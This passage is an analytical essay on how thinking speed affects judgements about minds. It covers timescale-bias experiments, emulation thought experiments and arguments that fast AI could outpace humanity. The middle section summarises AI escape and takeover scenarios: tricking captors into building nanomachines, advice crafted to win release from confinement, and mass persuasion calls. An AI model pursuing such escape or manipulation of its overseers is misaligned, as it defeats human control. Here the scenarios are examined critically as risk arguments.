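Study 4 is the closest to the thought experiments, because it changed only the contrast between the blob and its surroundings. Everyone watched the same blob eat the same objects for the same 35 seconds. If people judged the blob by its own speed, the background shouldn't have mattered. Scores did differ with the background, but it accounted for only about 4% of the variation, and the reported F value of 3.85 gives a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study is therefore weak support for the claim that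 people judge by relative speed.

Morewedge and colleagues propose that people have this bias because working out what others are thinking is most useful with creatures we might have to deal with. Guessing something's intentions is pointless if it is too fast to escape or so slow that we can walk round it. If this is right, the bias reflects how useful it is to look for a mind, and tells us little about whether one is there. The explanation is speculative, as none of the four studies tested it.

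### Liking people who walk at a normal pace

Jesse Preston, one of the three researchers, later helped challenge the original interpretation. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, pointed out that we like intelligence and competence in people, so participants might have given average walkers higher scores because they liked them more. To separate the two explanations, the researchers also asked about unpleasant mental traits, such as scheming. Scheming takes a good deal of mind, so if average walkers really seem to have more mind, people should also think them more capable of scheming.

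They didn't. The main study showed 96 students the videos of walkers from the earlier research, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive traits, such as smart and loyal | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Negative traits, such as scheming and jealous | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |
| Scheming alone | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |

General feelings about the walker accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and negative traits, but only 22% of the link with positive ones, so liking probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Some ratings also reflect ordinary inferences from how a person walks. For example, participants thought slow walkers were lonelier and fast walkers much less patient.

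The pilot study, with 51 students, included a question that is more relevant to digital minds. Participants rated how capable each walker was of being conscious, and speed made practically no difference. The slow walker scored 5.16, the average one 5.24 and the fast one 5.22. People presumably take it for granted that any pedestrian is conscious, so the result might not carry over to a machine. Hernandez and colleagues tested only human targets and leave open whether their explanation covers robots and blobs.

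In an undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) did not find the bias. She noticed that the slow and fast walkers in the original films moved at speeds people rarely choose, so she filmed actors and set their speeds at 3.92, 4.66 and 5.72 kilometres an hour, all within the normal range. The ratings from 64 students were almost identical, at 5.08 for the slow and medium walkers and 5.14 for the fast one.

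This is a real failure to replicate, but it has more than one possible explanation. Zhuzha also removed all the other pedestrians, so viewers had nobody in the film to compare the walker's speed with. The speeds were much closer together than in the original, and with about 20 people per speed she could easily have missed a small effect. The bias may appear only when a speed looks odd, as any emulation at a thousand times human speed certainly would if we could see it move.

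Strong evidence of a mind may also outweigh odd speed. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) asked people to describe films of two stick figures, and scored how much intention the descriptions contained. Playing the films at 23 frames a second instead of 10 lowered the scores when the figures drifted at random or did something simple together, such as chasing. The faster speed made no difference when one figure seemed to be tricking or teasing the other. Similarly, we might remain confident that a fast emulation has a mind if it writes jokes, even if the same speed would make us doubt that a blob has one.

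### Slow motion and intention

Slow-motion video makes people appear to move more slowly, but nobody doubts that they have minds. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) ran four experiments in which 1,610 participants watched either surveillance footage of a real murder or replays of violent contact in American football. Viewers who saw an action in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed, partly because they felt that the person had more time to act.

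Chicago Booth's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that viewers rated how much time a gunman had to assess the situation before firing at 55 out of 100 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion. In a simulation based on the results, 39 out of 1,000 juries unanimously found an intent to kill after normal-speed video, compared with 150 after slow motion. Requiring unanimity makes the gap look bigger. If the simulated juries had twelve independent members, those figures would correspond to about 76% and 85% of individual jurors finding an intent to kill.

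Viewers of slow-motion video who knew how much time had really passed still felt that the person had longer to act, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. Caruso told the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, for *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*, that showing people the video at both speeds reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Some evidence conflicts with this, at least on duration. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2022) note in *Slow motion bias* that people's overestimates of how long an action took seem to disappear once they know how much the video has been slowed.

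Mather and Breivik (2020) got a different result with more incidents and more expert viewers. In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, they showed 60 incidents from foreign leagues to 80 elite English referees and assistants. The officials judged 53.8% of the incidents deliberate at quarter speed and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference small enough to be chance and opposite to the expected direction. Slow motion made yellow-card offences look less deliberate, heavy and serious, but it tended to make red-card offences look worse.

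Mather and Breivik criticise the earlier football experiment for using a single clip and members of the public recruited online. Their own conclusion applies only to elite officials, who have years of practice at judging fouls, so both sets of results may be correct. People reading about emulations have no such training, so they are more like the online participants.

### Moving bodies and imagined thinkers

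None of these experiments tested speed of thought. Participants watched bodies and shapes move at no more than eight times the medium speed, whereas a reader of the mug story imagines a mind thinking at a thousand times human speed inside a computer that doesn't move. We therefore can't use timescale bias to predict how readers will react to a fast emulation. But the bias does make speed a plausible explanation when their judgement changes between versions of a story that are otherwise the same.

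People may even react in the opposite way to a mind that is only described. Zhuzha asked her participants to rate the mental capacities of a typical fast walker and a typical slow walker without showing them either. They rated the fast walker about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Calling a thinker "quick" is a compliment, and a story in which a mind runs a million times faster may leave readers more impressed by it rather than less willing to believe in it.

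The point of view probably matters too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky tell the mug story from the emulation's side, so it reads a newspaper at an ordinary pace while the mug creeps towards the floor. If timescale bias applies to imagined scenes, that version should favour the emulation. From outside, the same events are a burst of emails from a metal box before the mug lands. The program and the speed-up factor are identical, but the emulation now moves at an inhuman pace. Slow motion might also make the person with the mug look as if she dropped it on purpose. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses actual slow-motion footage to suggest how humans might look to much faster machines, and the slowing might likewise affect how we see the people in it.

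An emulation running at a thousand times human speed can consider many alternatives before a falling mug lands. A reader who credits it with deliberation may therefore be right, even if imagining the scene in slow motion is what persuaded her. Viewers who feel that a footballer in a slow-motion replay had longer to think are mistaken, because he had only as long as the play took on the pitch.

We also can't learn from the studies which speed gives the most accurate impression. Critics of Searle might use timescale bias to explain why the slow room seems mindless. But if human pace makes people too ready to attribute minds, Searle could use the same bias to explain why a computer that answers promptly seems to understand. To decide between them, we would need independent evidence of which systems have minds, and nobody has evidence about digital minds that both sides accept.

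## Testing arguments that fast minds would outpace humanity

Arguments about what fast minds could do to humanity don't depend on whether those minds are conscious, but they do need a step from fast thinking to fast results. A scenario told from the fast mind's point of view makes that step easy to miss, because it describes much of what the mind has time to think and little of what it has to wait for.

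### Three scenarios that go from speed to power

Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind does, but much faster. In the passage of his 2014 book that Milan quotes, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds. Bostrom invites readers to take what they roughly know a good scholar achieves in a year, multiply it by the speed-up factor, and conclude that a mind could be superintelligent through speed alone.

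Katja Grace's notes on the book, *Superintelligence 5*, describe two forms of superintelligence besides speed. Collective superintelligence comes from many smaller minds working together, and quality superintelligence is the ability to do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually lead to the others, so a mind that was only fast could use its time to design a cleverer one.

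Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom's co-author on the mug example, makes humanity the fast mind in his short story *That Alien Message*. The average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to change brightness, one every second. The changes encode a picture of 512 columns by 256 rows, which takes a month and a half to arrive. A second picture comes ten years later, and physicists realise that they are watching a video, frame by frame, from a universe with five dimensions of space.

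Millennia later, humans can see creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word "rock". These aliens seem to be running our universe as a simulation, and they aren't very bright. Humans persuade them to allow internet access, then trick one of them into mixing some vials that arrive in the post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, and the aliens are defeated. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for us.

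Readers side with the prisoners, so the escape seems patient and reasonable and the aliens' confidence seems foolish. They are then supposed to apply the same judgement to people who expect to keep a much faster AI shut in a box. (Yudkowsky's stated moral is a different one, that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations.)

The story is a poor test of speed alone, because the humans are also cleverer than the aliens, there are billions of them, and nobody gives the plan away in half a billion years. The escape would be much harder to believe with one person of average intelligence in their place. The speed-up factor is about 61 billion, some thirty thousand times the limit that the speed of light sets for a machine with the size and layout of a brain. Yudkowsky supposes that the aliens' physics allows far more powerful computers, but our engineers are limited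 to what our own physics allows. Critics add that the story's humans have a whole planet of laboratories, while an AI would start with whatever hardware people gave it.

Critch shows the same mismatch from a digital mind's point of view. He had spent about 12 years explaining why AI might wipe out humanity, and had found that when he described one way it could happen, people thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. He now begins with the general point that transistors switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire, so we might look like plants to a digital mind. He then shows a slow-motion film of people standing near a train as it stops, and asks the listener to imagine a year in which machines act for ten million years of their own time. He wants people to feel how little a nearly motionless humanity could do, and to conclude that humanity could die out in many ways.

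The film shows a much smaller difference in speed than the argument claims. It was said to be slowed a hundred times, but a commenter calculated from the camera's frame rate that the figure was probably 26. At the argument's figure of ten million times, one second beside the train would take almost four months to watch. That figure is itself doubtful because it compares one transistor with one neuron, and a computer needs many transistors to do a neuron's work. Another commenter thought that a hundredfold speed advantage was entirely plausible and that the argument would mostly hold at that speed.

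### Vinge's dog

These scenarios all start with a mind at least as capable as a human one. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, instead imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would "add up to any human insight".

A dog with a thousand years to practise opening doors may get very good at it, but most people will say it still wouldn't learn algebra. The value of extra time therefore depends on the quality of the mind that has it. Vinge thought the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about "strong" superhumanity, which requires more than running a mind faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates speed from intelligence by definition, so that speeding up a mind without any other relevant change doesn't count as making it more intelligent.

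The example of a sped-up dog doesn't show that a sped-up human would be harmless. People write things down and build on them, and a thousand years of doing so produced physics that nobody alive at the start could have understood. A reader can test her view by replacing the dog with a chimpanzee, then a four-year-old who never grows up, then an ordinary adult, then a team of good engineers, and asking each time whether the fast mind would outpace humanity. If her answer changes at the engineers, she thinks speed matters a great deal, but only for minds that can already do research.

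Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Bostrom expects that a fast human-level mind, unlike the dog, could rewire itself. If he is right, Vinge's distinction matters less in the long run.

Vinge did think that speed alone was enough to defeat confinement. He asks readers to imagine that masters who think a million times more slowly have shut them in their own house with limited access to data. Over a period of years, he says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set her free. He is too optimistic about the timing. If the masters take two minutes to read a page of advice, the prisoner waits nearly four years for them to finish it, and they still have to act on it. But three weeks on the masters' calendar gives her more than 57,000 years, so the delay doesn't save them. (Vinge thought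 that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.)

### The speed explosion

Chalmers uses "speed explosion" for what might happen if fast minds designed their own computers. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. AIs as good as those engineers then take over and run on the machines they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, three months and so on. This is Yudkowsky's version from 1996, and its total is finite:

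2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Clock time so far | Clock time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 3 years 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 1 minute |

Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says the laws of physics rule this out, but he still sees some reason to expect minds far faster than ours, since human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits.

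The series converges because every doubling takes the same two years of the engineers' own time. This treats thinking as the only thing that takes time, and the twentieth doubling as no harder to work out than the first. In the last row of the table, a factory would have to build and install a new generation of computers in one minute.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as much thinking as the one before. The engineers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long by the clock, and for r below 2 the total is

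2 / (1 − r/2) years

If r is 1.5, the total is eight years. If r is 2, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion.

If instead the thinking needed for each generation stays constant but each takes three months to build, however fast its designers think, twenty doublings take about nine years. Speed never becomes infinite, but it eventually grows about sixteenfold a year for as long as the doublings last.

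In 1996, Yudkowsky told an internet mailing list that "recursive Moore's Law" could master any task, however quickly its difficulty grew. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that the doubling needed a more detailed argument. Another list member responded that if the computers start out as intelligent as people, speed alone is enough. This answers Hanson's first point, but the doubling is itself a task that might get harder.

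Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article as obsolete. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers might cut the doubling time from 18 months to something like 17. His example speeds up the engineers' tools, not the engineers, so it doesn't refute the series. But it illustrates how little a faster input helps when something else causes the delay.

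Chalmers traces the argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which in fact describes a growing number of researchers instead of faster ones. Let c be the size of the computer science community, with the human one counting as 1, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In Solomonoff's model, researchers make computing cheaper, which allows more artificial researchers to be bought. He assumed that a research community that stayed the size of the human one would double the computing power a dollar buys every four years. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, the model's research community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. He warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and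 predicted only that growth would be at least a hundredfold.

Solomonoff's model doesn't require any individual mind to run fast, so rejecting million-fold speed-ups doesn't refute it. But it does assume that research will keep bringing prices down at the same rate, which he admitted was partly a matter of faith.

### Amdahl's law and the things that don't speed up

Many processes take just as long however quickly anyone thinks. Cells take time to divide, concrete takes time to set, and customers and officials read at human speed. A fast mind can't simply speed up its body to match, because making a drone fly a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the kinetic energy. *Superintelligence 6* reports that the writer Kevin Kelly thinks faster thought would do little for progress, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

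Amdahl's law puts numbers on this objection. Computer scientists use it for programs that can share only part of their work among many processors, and Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives the formula. For a project in which thinking takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes n times faster, it becomes

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

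With f at 0.9 and n at 1,000, this is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster overall | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 999 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

A ten-year project that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting would still take a year and three days at a thousand times human speed, and a year and five minutes at a million times. In most of the table, the share of waiting matters far more than the speed-up factor, which is the number people usually emphasize in these scenarios. That share depends on the project. A proof in pure mathematics may be nearly all thinking, while a study that follows patients for thirty years is nearly all waiting.

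Even a modest overall speed-up may be enough to beat a rival. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster gains more than a month every year, and would outcompete an otherwise equal mind. A commenter on Critch's post imagined a war in which one side gets only four days for every year the other side gets, roughly a hundredfold difference in speed. Amdahl's law limits how quickly fast minds could change the world, but humans might still be unable to keep up with them.

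### Branwen's time chamber

Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* begins with a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people spend a year inside while one day passes outside, a speed-up of 365 times.

Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for it. The occupants age a year, can't send or receive anything, and can't replace a failed hard drive until the door opens. If Google sent in its programmers, they would come out with a year's worth of new code, but people outside would still have to test it at ordinary speed.

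Branwen argues that an emulation would escape most of these problems. It could stay in contact with the outside world, and even slow replies would be better than a year without any. It could draw on ordinary power stations and factories, copy or modify itself, and earn a dozen PhDs without growing old. While waiting for a result, it could work on something else or slow itself down. He suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are picturing the sealed room.

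A fast mind need not sit idle while it waits for a slow process, because it can work on something else. This raises the total amount of work done but doesn't finish the first job any sooner. If a drug trial takes a year, an emulation with fifty other projects still gets the result after a year.

In a footnote, Branwen also uses Amdahl's law against the people who cite it. As software gets faster, a team of humans and software spends more and more of its time waiting for the humans. The team and its rivals then each have a reason to remove humans from the work.

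### Thinking instead of testing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that minds a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes but leaves an hour of shopping, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast.

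They deny that the waiting is fixed, however, because a fast thinker can spend thought to save experiments:

- It may find that old observations already contain the answer.
- It may design a quicker test, or run many rough tests side by side and untangle the results.
- It may ask a laboratory for one bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs separately.
- It may build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, and skip the test.

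If better planning cut the year of waiting in the ten-year project to one month, the project would take about 34 days, a speedup of more than a hundred times. A clever mind would change the plan, so the formula, which holds only for a fixed plan, would give the wrong answer.

The historical evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer is weaker. The Human Genome Project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, and improved equipment helped.

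They also say that it took eight years to test general relativity on new data, from the 1919 eclipse, although careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the eight years seem to run from his 1911 prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. That prediction was only half the correct value. He corrected it by reasoning, which supports their case, but anyone who had skipped the test in 1911 would have relied on a wrong number.

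The same issue arises in Yudkowsky's alien story, where the humans can work out so much because the frames already contain the answer. When two theories fit all the existing data equally well and neither is simpler, another million years of thought won't settle which is right, so somebody has to run an experiment.

### The dispute under Critch's post

Critch's slow-motion film leaves all of this out. One commenter asked whether it moved people towards an accurate view of the risk or merely persuaded them. The film is most likely to sway people who won't think of the bottleneck objection themselves. The commenter wanted Critch to add at least one concrete attack that an AI could carry out because of its speed and humans could not.

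A defender replied that the film and the argument improve the thinking of people who see no risk at all more reliably than most short explanations do. Critch avoided describing specific attacks partly because people tend to refute the one they hear and then relax.

Others tried to explain how a fast AI could outpace humanity. One suggested that it could talk to thousands of people at once, give each of them a human's full attention, and end the call with anyone it failed to impress. It might also hold a thousand remote jobs and hire employees for physical work. The original critic agreed that this was a real advantage of speed, but thought that an uprising organised by telephone would still depend too much on humans.

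The phone calls are a better guide than the film to what speed does and doesn't gain. A ten-minute call still takes ten minutes, because the person on the other end talks at human speed. But a mind running a thousand times faster could handle up to a thousand such calls at once by switching between them in the gaps between words. The example also gives a sceptic something to check, such as whether anyone would notice the calls.

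Critch said he had tried the argument on about 30 people, half of whom saw the film. All of them seemed more thoughtful after he compared humans to plants, and those who saw the film spent considerably longer coming up with ways things could go wrong. These were his own impressions from conversation, and thinking of more dangers doesn't necessarily make people better at telling which are real.

The critic didn't mind if the film led someone who had dismissed the idea to want more research. The critic's only worry was that viewers would forget how slow physical processes are. This position seems fair. A film can justify investigating the danger, but anyone who concludes that humans would lose needs to describe at least one way fast minds could get around those physical delays.

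## Deciding how much technology to describe

A writer can stipulate a fast mind (a bare case) or also describe the technology that produces it (a detailed case). Someone who argues that fast minds would outpace humanity has to describe some technology, because factories and laboratories limit how quickly thinking produces results, but an argument about pain may not need any.

Within two pages, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use one thought experiment that explains the technology and one that doesn't. When they ask whether a fast AI in pain should get help before a human, they don't explain how anyone built the AI. But they give a three-stage account of how engineers might make the copy that watches the mug fall. Vinge never explained how to speed up the dog in his example, and technical details would not have helped his argument.

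### Four versions of the fast mind

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's detailed case, technicians first scan a brain, which may destroy it. For the scan, they might vitrify the brain (turn it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices, and use microscopes and image-recognition software to map its neurons and their connections. They then combine the map with a neuroscience library that specifies how each type of neuron and connection behaves. Finally, they run the resulting model on a powerful computer.

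In Mogensen's story about Simone, researchers scatter tiny probes through her nervous system at birth to record her life. The probes capture all her neural activity, down to the molecular level. The researchers later set the pace of each run by adjusting the computer's clock speed.

St. Jules's thought experiment involves two brains and no computer. The brains are identical and go through the same events, but signals travel twice as fast in one of them. He conceded that this may be physically impossible except through relativity, but thought that the right theory of consciousness shouldn't depend on whether it is possible. Relativity wouldn't produce the difference he describes, since a brain on a very fast ship still runs at the normal rate by its own clock.

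| Version | What it specifies | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open | What new doubt it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast AI and a human, both in pain | That one mind is faster | Only what the writer stipulates, such as the intensity of the pain | What the AI is faster than, and in what sense | Whether the AI feels anything |
| St. Jules's two brains | Signals at twice the speed, with half the time between firings | The material, the structure and the order of events | How anyone could speed up living tissue | Whether the chemistry of a brain allows it |
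| Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scan, model and program | How a brain becomes a program | The person's memories, personality and ways of thinking when the scan takes place | What happens to the copy afterwards | Whether slices of a dead brain contain enough information |
| Mogensen's lifelong recording | A complete record of neural activity, and a way to change the speed | Every experience and its place in the sequence | What happens between the computer's steps | Whether running through a record creates a new life, and whether the pauses break it up |

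The two detailed cases are not interchangeable. A copy that watches a mug fall has to react to something new, so it needs a working model of a brain. A record of Simone's past activity contains no reaction to a mug that someone drops after her death. But if two copies start from the same scan, run at different speeds and interact with the outside world, they will meet different events and soon live different lives. We could then no longer compare the same toothache at two speeds, unless the writer also fixed everything that reaches the copies from outside.

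Both subjects in St. Jules's version are living brains, so it suits readers who doubt that computers can be conscious. It is a poor choice for an argument that needs a speed-up factor of a million, because a living brain's quickest nerve fibres would then have to carry signals at half the speed of light.

### Three jobs that a detail can do

Some technical details specify what stays the same between two cases, some show that a case is possible, and others may just make the story vivid.

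In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by Teletransporter. He nervously presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The information then takes three minutes to travel by radio to a machine that will build his replica.

The exact record matters because it makes the replica physically just like Parfit. Destroying the original also matters, since otherwise two people would have a claim to be Parfit. Sending the information by radio helps show that the case is possible, because nothing has to travel faster than light. The green button and his nervousness make the story vivid. The three-minute signal time looks more technical than the button, but it is just as dispensable. It is right only when Mars is near its closest to Earth, and a signal takes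 more than twenty minutes when Mars is on the far side of the sun, but correcting the figure would not change any premise of his argument.

The technical details a thought experiment needs depend on the claim it is meant to support. The mug story needs its video camera to support the claim that the outside world would look slow, but not the claim that the copy gets through 17 minutes of processing in a second.

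Vivid detail is harmless when a writer only wants to explain something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) notes that few people would object to thought experiments that illustrate a complicated state of affairs, and that the controversy is about using imagined scenarios to investigate reality. When a writer uses a scenario to investigate reality, only the first two kinds of detail can support a conclusion.

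Readers can mistake vivid detail for evidence that something is possible. After following the brain through the slicing machine and under the microscope, they may feel that somebody has explained how to copy a mind. But the description covers only how to collect the data. It leaves the hard part to the "library" of neuroscience, which doesn't exist yet, and no scan, however good, would satisfy a biological theorist.

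### A slower clock and the pauses between steps

The clock speed in Simone's story may change what the story shows, even though it sounds like a purely technical detail.

A processor's clock sends out regular pulses. At each pulse, small memory cells called registers capture the values that have reached them. Signals then pass through the circuits and settle into new values. If the next pulse arrives before the signals have settled, the results are wrong, as the article *Clock rate* explains. Slowing the clock doesn't cause this problem, because the signals settle as quickly as before and the circuit then waits for the next pulse.

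A commenter raised this point on an online forum, under Mogensen's summary of his working paper. The commenter wrote that slowing the clock only lengthens the delay between one round of signals and the next, apart from small effects of temperature and voltage. They thought the delay didn't matter morally, for the same reason that a period of unconsciousness doesn't, and asked whether Mogensen agreed and whether it changed his practical conclusions. He didn't reply in the thread, where he had just told someone else that the argument he was criticising assumes that changing the clock speed changes how much objective time the experiences fill.

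Suppose signals take 0.2 nanoseconds to settle and the researchers run Simone's 80-year life on the same machine at two clock rates. These figures are invented.

| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Clock pulses per second | 4 billion | 4,000 |
| Time from one pulse to the next | 0.25 ns | 250,000 ns |
| Time for which signals are changing after each pulse | 0.2 ns | 0.2 ns |
| Clock time for the whole life | 42 minutes | 80 years |
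| Total time for which signals are changing | 34 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Clock time for the day-long toothache | 0.09 seconds | 1 day |
| Time for which signals are changing during the toothache | 0.07 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

(At 4,000 pulses a second, the machine would need an enormous number of circuits working side by side to keep pace with a living brain.)

The researchers can't avoid the pauses by starting with a machine that is fully busy at normal human speed and turning the clock up. Even in the fast run above, they could raise the rate by only another quarter before the signals no longer had time to settle. To get both an 80-year run and a 42-minute run from one machine by changing its clock, they need one that is idle for almost all of the slow run.

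### Whether the slow toothache is stretched or interrupted

Discussing a similar question about brains, Mogensen points out that even if the content of our experience changes in jumps, consciousness need not switch off between one experience and the next. A liquid crystal display holds each image until the next one replaces it, whereas an old film projector closes a shutter between frames, leaving the cinema screen black for part of every second.

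If Simone's experience is like the display, each state of the computer sustains her pain until the next pulse, and her toothache in the slow run hurts all day. If it is like the projector, she feels pain only while signals are changing, so her day of toothache contains 0.07 seconds of pain, in bursts of a fifth of a nanosecond.

| How we measure the pain | Experience is like the display | Experience is like the projector |
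|---|---|---|
| By clock time | The slow toothache is a million times worse | The two are equally bad |
| By processing time | The two are equally bad | The two are equally bad |

The story was meant to show that clock time is the wrong measure, but on the projector view, the clock time that contains pain is the same in every run. Someone who measures pain by the clock can agree that the runs contain equal amounts of pain, and the story gives her no reason to change her mind. So a fact about how processors work could remove a premise from an argument about ethics.

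Her way out creates another problem, though. The original Simone had toothache for a whole day. If her brain had no such pauses, she was in pain for more than a million times as long as her copy in the slow run, even though that copy lives at the same pace as she did. (Individual neurons do fall silent between firings, but they fire at different moments, so the brain as a whole stays active. A computer's single clock can bring all its circuits to rest together.) A second computer, built from slower parts that are rarely idle, could run the same life at the same speed. On this view, its copy would complain about the same tooth at the same moments but suffer a million times as much, which few people will believe.

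On the projector view, the slow machine's copy of Simone is also conscious for less than a millionth of the time, a condition that seemed absurd for human beings. Mogensen's (1 + y/x) limit is therefore 250,000 divided by 0.2, or 1.25 million. Turning the machine's clock up to the fast rate would make each minute of pain a million times worse, because pain would fill a million times as much of the minute.

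A good reason to doubt the projector view is that a clock pulse is far shorter than any experience we know of. Mogensen suggested to another commenter that the division of experience into frames may be a high-level psychological fact, so frames needn't match the smallest units of time in physics. If so, they needn't match the steps of a computation either. A window of 450 milliseconds, the length suggested by the experiment with shifted lines, would cover 1,800 pulses in the slow run. If no single pulse contains a pain, it is strange to ask whether Simone is in pain between two of them. The question may be like asking whether a match continues while the ball is out of play. The match clock keeps running in football and stops in basketball, and studying the players more closely wouldn't show which convention is right. But most of us believe there is a fact about whether somebody is in pain,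 so we can't comfortably leave that to convention.

Two other suggestions from the thread show how much depends on this. A commenter called Vasco imagined a mind made of a single bit, which is conscious when the bit is 1. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 has a welfare of 2. At half speed, each state lasts twice as long, so the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and has a welfare of 4. This is a simple case of the display view. But to run the mind at double speed, he added neighbouring states together instead of shortening them, which again gives a welfare of 2. On his rules, slowing the mind down doubles its welfare, but speeding it up leaves its welfare unchanged.

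Another commenter asked what would follow if conscious moments had no length, with gaps in between. Their lengths would add up to zero however many moments of agony there were, so we would have to count the moments instead. Simone's two runs contain the same number of steps, so counting would make them equal again. Mogensen found the objection interesting and said he would have to think more about it.

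A writer who wants Simone's story to test clock time should therefore say that everything in the slow run takes longer, including the signals. The same share of each second is then idle at both speeds, and the slow toothache takes up more clock time whether experience is like the display or the projector.

### Wilkes on missing background

The pauses are an example of what worried the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who criticised the use of thought experiments about personal identity in *Real People* (1988). She held thought experiments to the standards of real ones, which isolate a single variable and control the background conditions. She thought that philosophers who imagine people splitting in two fail to do this. We would need to know how often people split, and whether anyone could predict or prevent it. She also asked of the society in which it happens, "Does it have such institutions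 as marriage?" Without such details, she thought, we can't predict what we would say about these people.

Some conclusions about fast minds also depend on how the technology works. If the law lets the police hold a suspect for 24 hours without charge, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed could be held for about two years and nine months of processing. Whether the law would be outrageous depends on details missing from this example, such as whether the emulation can slow itself down while it waits and whether its friends run at the same speed.

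Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a similar warning about moral rules. Many of our rules depend on unstated assumptions about human conditions, and they think it is a mistake to treat such "mid-level" principles as basic moral truths. In their example, an upload wants as large a clan as possible. It copies itself, and its copies, which share the wish, do the same until the clan can't pay for electricity and storage. Most of us accept both that people may decide how many children to have and that society should feed children whose parents can't. Those rules can coexist because human children take nine months to arrive and grow up slowly, but they conflict when a family can double in an hour.

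Wilkes's objection is weaker when the question is narrower. For example, whether the same toothache is equally bad at two speeds doesn't depend on marriage or the police. It may depend on what happens between two clock pulses, but a writer who notices this can address it in a sentence.

Other philosophers have resisted the objection in its original setting. In *Transplant Thought-Experiments*, Beck discusses stories about surgeons moving a person's cerebrum into another body. He reports that Wilkes and Marya Schechtman attribute the apparent lesson of such stories to a lack of detail, and his subtitle refers to "costly mistakes" in discounting them. In *Thought experiments in personal identity*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2017) calls Wilkes's position "deeply problematic" and instead recommends the mental-model account, on which a reader builds a simplified mental model of the situation and works out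 what would happen in it.

Every model leaves something out, so an omission matters only if filling it in would change the answer. In the toothache example, specifying the computer's colour wouldn't change the answer, but specifying how it slows down might.

### Dennett and Parfit on unrealistic cases

Quotewise, a collection of quotations, attributes to Dennett the rule of thumb that a thought experiment's usefulness is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality". One of his targets was Swampman, an exact copy of a living man that forms by accident in a swamp. According to Big Think, Dennett warned against trusting our intuitions too quickly about something so remote from anything we have met.

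The rule is hard to apply to fast minds, because a case can depart from reality in more than one way. St. Jules changes the speed by a factor of only two, but nobody knows how living tissue could do that. Mogensen's fast run changes the speed a millionfold and may not break any law of physics, but it needs recording equipment that nobody can build. It isn't clear which case is further from reality.

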